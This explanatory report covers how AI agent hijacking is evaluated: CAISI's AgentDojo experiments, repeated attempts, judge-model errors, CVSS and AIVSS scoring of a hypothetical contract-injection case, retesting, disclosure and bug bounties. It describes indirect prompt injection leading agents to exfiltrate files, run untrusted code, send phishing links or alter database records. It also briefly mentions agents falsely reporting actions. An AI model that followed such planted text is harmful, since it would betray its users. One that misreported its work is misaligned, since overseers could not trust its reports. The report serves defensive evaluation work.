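In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports an experiment on repetition and the choice of attack. The tested agents ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models on AgentDojo, the benchmark for indirect injection. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect injection that leads an agent to take harmful actions.

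AgentDojo has four simulated environments, for office work, travel, Slack and banking. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent comes across text planted by an attacker while doing it. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. CAISI's staff fixed bugs in the existing scenarios and added three kinds of harm: running a program from an untrusted address, sending out a user's files in bulk, and emailing personalised phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. They could frequently make the agent do all three.

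Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the office tasks. They tested the attacks on the remaining office tasks, so an attack could not score well merely by fitting the tasks used to develop it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

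A team that used only the existing attacks would have greatly underestimated what a determined attacker could do. More trials would not have corrected this, because repeating a weak attack only gives a more precise estimate of its success rate. The 3 per cent limit from 100 failures also applies only to the attacks tested.

To measure the effect of repetition, CAISI tried attacks with five different goals 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent on one attempt to 80 per cent over 25. If each attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success in every case, all 25 would have failed in fewer than one case in a billion, but they failed in about a fifth of cases. The attacks probably worked easily in some cases and almost never in others. Calculating the effect of repetition separately for each scenario is therefore better than applying the formula to an average.

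The 57 per cent average also combined very different harms, so a developer would not know from it which to prevent first. One of the five goals was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to send out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. CAISI found that stealing files succeeded less often, but argued that its consequences still made it important. Running a malicious script was frequent and severe.

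Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, but the method still applies. A team with too little time to write its own attacks can borrow some, if it chooses them carefully. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that in Gray Swan's later contest on indirect injection, attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Resistance to attacks borrowed from a weak model is therefore limited evidence that a model is secure.

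### Automated judges and untested areas

Nobody can read thousands of transcripts closely, so teams often use another model to judge answers that a simple program cannot score. The judge may wrongly record a successful attack because a refusal repeats the harmful request or because an agent falsely reports that it sent a file. It may also miss dangerous advice in a language it handles poorly. The transcript contains the attacker's text, which can influence the judge as well as the agent.

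Even a small false-alarm rate can distort the results when an attack rarely works. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 runs, 10 attacks succeed. The judge catches 9 of them but also flags 2 per cent of the 990 failed runs, or about 20. It therefore reports about 29 successes, almost three times the true number.

People can check a random sample of flagged and unflagged runs to estimate the judge's error rates. The team can then correct the result:

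true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.029 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1 per cent. The correction is fragile when the reported rate is close to the false-alarm rate, because a small error in either one changes the answer a lot. With only 29 flagged runs, it would be safer for someone to read them all, along with a sample of the rest to look for missed successes. The team should also keep the same judge for the retest, because a stricter or more lenient one could make an unchanged product look better or worse.

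Scoring cannot make up for a route that the team never tested. OWASP advises teams to set minimum coverage before they start, including which layers they will test, how deeply and with how many attack inputs. The report should list what they left out and why, for example because the client provided no test account for a shared inbox. The client can then pay for another test or leave the inbox disconnected.

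### Severity scores for software and for agents

A company with 40 findings has to decide which to repair first. Many teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate software flaws. FIRST, an American non-profit organisation for incident response teams, maintains CVSS and sets out version 4.0 in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023).

The base score, from 0 to 10, depends on how an attacker can exploit the flaw and what harm would result. Raters record whether the attacker can work over a network, must evade a security measure, depends on particular conditions in the target system, needs an account, or needs another person to do something. They then rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system and in any others the attack affects. A score of 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical.

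Raters assume that the attacker knows the flaw perfectly and that the outcome is a reasonable worst case. A company that uses the product can then adjust the score for known attacks and its own defences. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the individual ratings too, so others can see how the rater reached the score.

According to NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk". FIRST leaves each company to separately consider the number of affected customers, financial losses and damage to reputation.

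OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with the CVSS base score and raises it according to what the agent can do. The project released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The rater gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors, such as its freedom to act without approval, the power of its tools and its memory between sessions. The rest is arithmetic:

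uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × *M*

*F* is the sum of the ten factors. *T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated a working attack and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. *M* is 1 with weak or no mitigations, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones that the company has validated.

The uplift adds part of the difference between the CVSS score and 10, so a minor flaw's score can rise a lot. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goals of an assistant with long-term memory, and the score rises from 2.1 (low) to 7.1 (high). In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for instance by shortening its memory, because most of the score comes from how the company uses the agent.

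### One finding rated both ways

Suppose the company assistant also reads new contracts that suppliers upload to a web portal and, each night, enters the terms in a supplier database without an employee's involvement. A tester with an ordinary supplier account uploads a contract containing hidden instructions. In 10 of 200 runs, the assistant sets that supplier's late-delivery penalty to zero.

In CVSS terms, the attack works over a network, requires a low-privilege account and doesn't need anyone else to act. The tester doesn't have to evade a security measure. If the rater treats the assistant and its database as one system, the only impact is a small loss of integrity, because one field in one record changes. These ratings give a base score of 5.3, which is medium.

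The AIVSS rating needs the ten factors as well. The reasons in the table follow OWASP's scoring guide.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | The assistant changes live records without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can write only to the supplier database |
| Natural language | 1 | Text in a contract can drive a tool call |
| Context | 0.5 | It uses a narrow set of information about each supplier |
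| Non-determinism | 1 | The same contract can produce different results, with weak safeguards |
| Opacity | 0.5 | The logs explain only some of its actions |
| Memory, changing identity, other agents and self-modification | 0 | It has none of these |

The factors add up to 4.5, and the tester has demonstrated a working attack. The uplift is (10 − 5.3) × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 2.05. If the only defence is a warning in the system prompt, the final score is 7.4, which is high.

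OWASP cautions that AIVSS and CVSS scores are not directly comparable, so the increase does not mean that CVSS is wrong by 2.1 points. The two ratings do point to different repairs, because CVSS describes a small unauthorised change to a database, while AIVSS also accounts for an assistant that follows instructions in the text it reads and edits records overnight without supervision.

CVSS leaves out the success rate almost entirely. FIRST tells raters not to count the number of attempts as attack complexity. A rater could lower the score by recording a special attack requirement, as FIRST does for race conditions, where success depends on timing the attacker does not fully control. But there are only two categories to choose from, so an attack that works on 5 per cent of attempts could get the same rating as one that works on 0.05 per cent.

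AIVSS does not include the success rate either, and its non-determinism factor can lower the score when an attack becomes more reliable. Suppose the developers fix the assistant's settings so that it treats the same contract identically every night, and the attack then works every time. The attack is now 20 times as reliable, but the factor falls from 1 to 0 and the AIVSS score falls from 7.4 to 6.9. OWASP includes the factor because unpredictable behaviour is harder to test and contain, but the factor can't replace a measured success rate.

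The score also depends on the rater's judgement. If another rater gave two factors half a point less, the result would again be 6.9, which is medium. Partial mitigations would reduce the original 7.4 to 6.1, and strong ones would reduce it to 4.9, which is below the CVSS score, although OWASP describes that score as a floor. OWASP calls the limit on the mitigation discount provisional and plans to adjust it using data from companies that use the system.

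AIVSS may also be less useful than CVSS for choosing between serious findings. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, three of them critical. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven critical and three high. High scores are unsurprising because OWASP chose serious risks and assumed weak mitigations, but a company whose findings are nearly all rated critical still has to decide which to fix first. OWASP advises readers to treat scores in the same band as equivalent and never to average them. The AIVSS project is also working on decision trees that would turn the scores into repair decisions.

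Neither score includes the money at stake. If a late delivery would cost the supplier £2 million in penalties, changing the one field could matter more to the company than a critical flaw in the staff canteen's menu page. The report should therefore give the score along with what the assistant changed, how often, and how many contracts one supplier can upload. If the attempts were independent, a supplier with 20 uploads would have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success.

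### Repairing and retesting

The simplest fix for the supplier portal is a rule in the database tool that blocks any change to a penalty unless an employee has approved it. The tester can call the tool directly to confirm that it blocks an unapproved change, then try related fields and other ways of reaching the database. This normally takes a few requests. The tester should also check that an approved change still works. Majumdar and colleagues recommend tracking each problem until someone has verified that its fix introduces no new problems.

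After a repair to the model, the team needs to measure the attack's success rate again. Suppose the developers mark the contract more clearly as outside data, and the attack now succeeds in 4 of 200 runs (2 per cent) instead of 10 (5 per cent). Even if the repair had no effect, two sets of 200 runs would differ by six or more successes about one time in seven. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent, by the usual standard of statistical significance, the team would need about 900 runs before the repair and 900 after it.

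The retest also needs new attacks. The developers know the original contract, and a filter that recognises its wording could reduce the measured rate to zero without protecting against much else. The team can keep some attacks secret and write others after studying the repair. It should also test the assistant on ordinary contracts, because one that refuses to read any contract would pass every attack test.

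If the model still fails occasionally, it is hard to say when the finding is closed. Sinha and colleagues propose treating a weakness with no complete fix as a class, and each specific case as a separate vulnerability within it. Security teams already distinguish in a similar way between the types of weakness in the CWE catalogue and the individual flaws in CVE. For example, "The assistant can follow instructions in documents" would be a class, and "A supplier can cancel its own penalties through the portal" would be a vulnerability within it. The company can close the vulnerability once the database tool refuses the change, but the class stays open, and someone has to consider it again when the company gives the assistant another tool.

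This means a company doesn't have to report the portal as vulnerable forever because language models remain open to injection, and can't claim to have solved injection because it repaired the portal. The team still has to judge what counts as a separate instance. If a second hidden instruction changes the delivery date instead of the penalty, the team has to decide whether this is a new vulnerability or evidence that the first repair was too narrow.

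Sinha and colleagues point out that conventional security also has problems nobody can fully patch. One is Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. Another is the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet and is insecure by design but too widespread to replace. In such cases, engineers block known attacks where they can, make others harder to carry out and add further layers of defence. Model weaknesses therefore do not require an entirely new way of managing repairs, though they make such cases much more common.

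### One discipline or two

Researchers who find a software flaw often use coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately to the supplier and allow time for a repair before publishing. This process is harder when the same weakness affects models from many companies. Sinha and colleagues cite the method that Nasr and colleagues used in 2023 to extract training text from ChatGPT. OpenAI patched the problem, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Better coordination might have prevented that. Disclosure is harder still for openly released models, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

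Sinha and colleagues use such cases to argue that AI red teaming should merge into cyber red teaming. Security teams already have disclosure procedures, methods for modelling attackers and shared tools, and extending these would cost less than building a second set. Cyber red teams also adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices without splitting into separate disciplines.

Their paper also summarises the opposing view. Supporters of this view consider AI different in kind from other software and want separate centres for disclosing AI vulnerabilities and separate bounties (payments for reported flaws) with their own rules. They fear that security's existing structure is the wrong one to impose on such a fast-changing field.

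Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers use whichever route is easiest, whether it involves software or a model. Components that are safe alone can be vulnerable in combination, and good controls can secure a system built from insecure components. They would have the merged team consult specialists on harms outside security, such as psychologists on mental health or virologists on biological weapons.

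This reply supports joint testing better than joint reporting. SalesBleed shows why one team should examine both a web form and the agent that reads it. It gives less reason to report a parser bug and a model's tendency to follow instructions from untrusted sources to the same people, with the same deadline and standard of proof. A supporter of separate channels could accept everything Sinha and colleagues say about attackers and still want different rules for reports.

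Separate channels also have a drawback, because the person who discovers a chain like SalesBleed may not know which part is the cause, and each team could decide that the problem belongs to the other. Majumdar and colleagues are between the two camps. They think AI red teaming has broader goals than penetration testing, but want it to draw on security's long experience of testing and reporting.

### OpenAI's bounty for safety and abuse

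OpenAI has tried separate rules for safety and security reports. On 25 March 2026, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Its existing Security Bug Bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The teams running the two programmes sort the reports and can transfer them between programmes.

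The safety programme covers attacks in which outside text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful. It also covers agents that perform prohibited actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to evade account suspensions. Flaws that let someone reach data or features beyond their permissions belong in the security programme.

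For hijacking, the harmful behaviour must be reproducible at least 50 per cent of the time. The supplier portal attack works 5 per cent of the time, so it would not qualify, even though a supplier who uploaded 20 contracts would probably succeed. The threshold is a reasonable way to limit the work of checking reports, since staff can quickly reproduce an attack that works half the time, but it would be a poor test of whether a weakness is dangerous.

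The announcement also doesn't specify a number of trials, which matters for attacks near the threshold. An attack with a true success rate of 50 per cent has about a 62 per cent chance of succeeding at least five times in ten, while one with a true rate of 30 per cent has about a 15 per cent chance. Researchers could better judge whether an attack meets the threshold if OpenAI specified, for example, 50 runs on a named version of the product.

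OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the public programme, along with other ways around its content rules that cause no demonstrable harm, such as making a model use rude language. It handles some serious jailbreaks privately. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. A universal jailbreak is one that defeats OpenAI's whole set of biosafety test questions.

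For problems outside the listed categories, OpenAI may pay for a report that identifies a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". These requirements suit specific flaws with obvious fixes, such as a missing confirmation before an agent sends money. They are much harder to meet for a general weakness, such as a tendency to believe false claims in documents, which has no obvious fix however much harm it might cause.

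The arrangement gives some support to both sides of the merger dispute. OpenAI evidently found that safety reports needed their own scope and standard of evidence, as advocates of separate bounties argue. But it also needed a way to transfer reports between teams, and its safety programme covers data theft through prompt injection, which many penetration testers would call a security problem. OpenAI has not published how many reports it transfers or how long they take, figures that would show whether the division works.

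### Legal protection for testers

A penetration tester under contract has the client's written permission. An independent researcher usually has only the company's published policy, and may face a lawsuit or an account ban for testing without permission. Sinha and colleagues want companies to offer reasonable legal protection through bounties and research exemptions, and to let researchers publish after a grace period. In return, researchers should act in good faith, stay within the agreed limits and follow the disclosure policy.

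OpenAI's bounty announcement requires anyone testing MCP risks to comply with the terms of any third parties, such as a firm that runs an MCP server. It lists what OpenAI will reward but contains no promise about lawsuits or account bans, so a researcher should look for such terms in the programme's full rules before starting.

Protection can also depend on what a bounty covers. If a company protects only research that qualifies for its bounty, someone who studies jailbreaks or attacks with a 5 per cent success rate may have no protection and may decide not to report what they find. The company could avoid this by promising not to sue or ban people who test responsibly and submit such reports, even if it does not pay for them.
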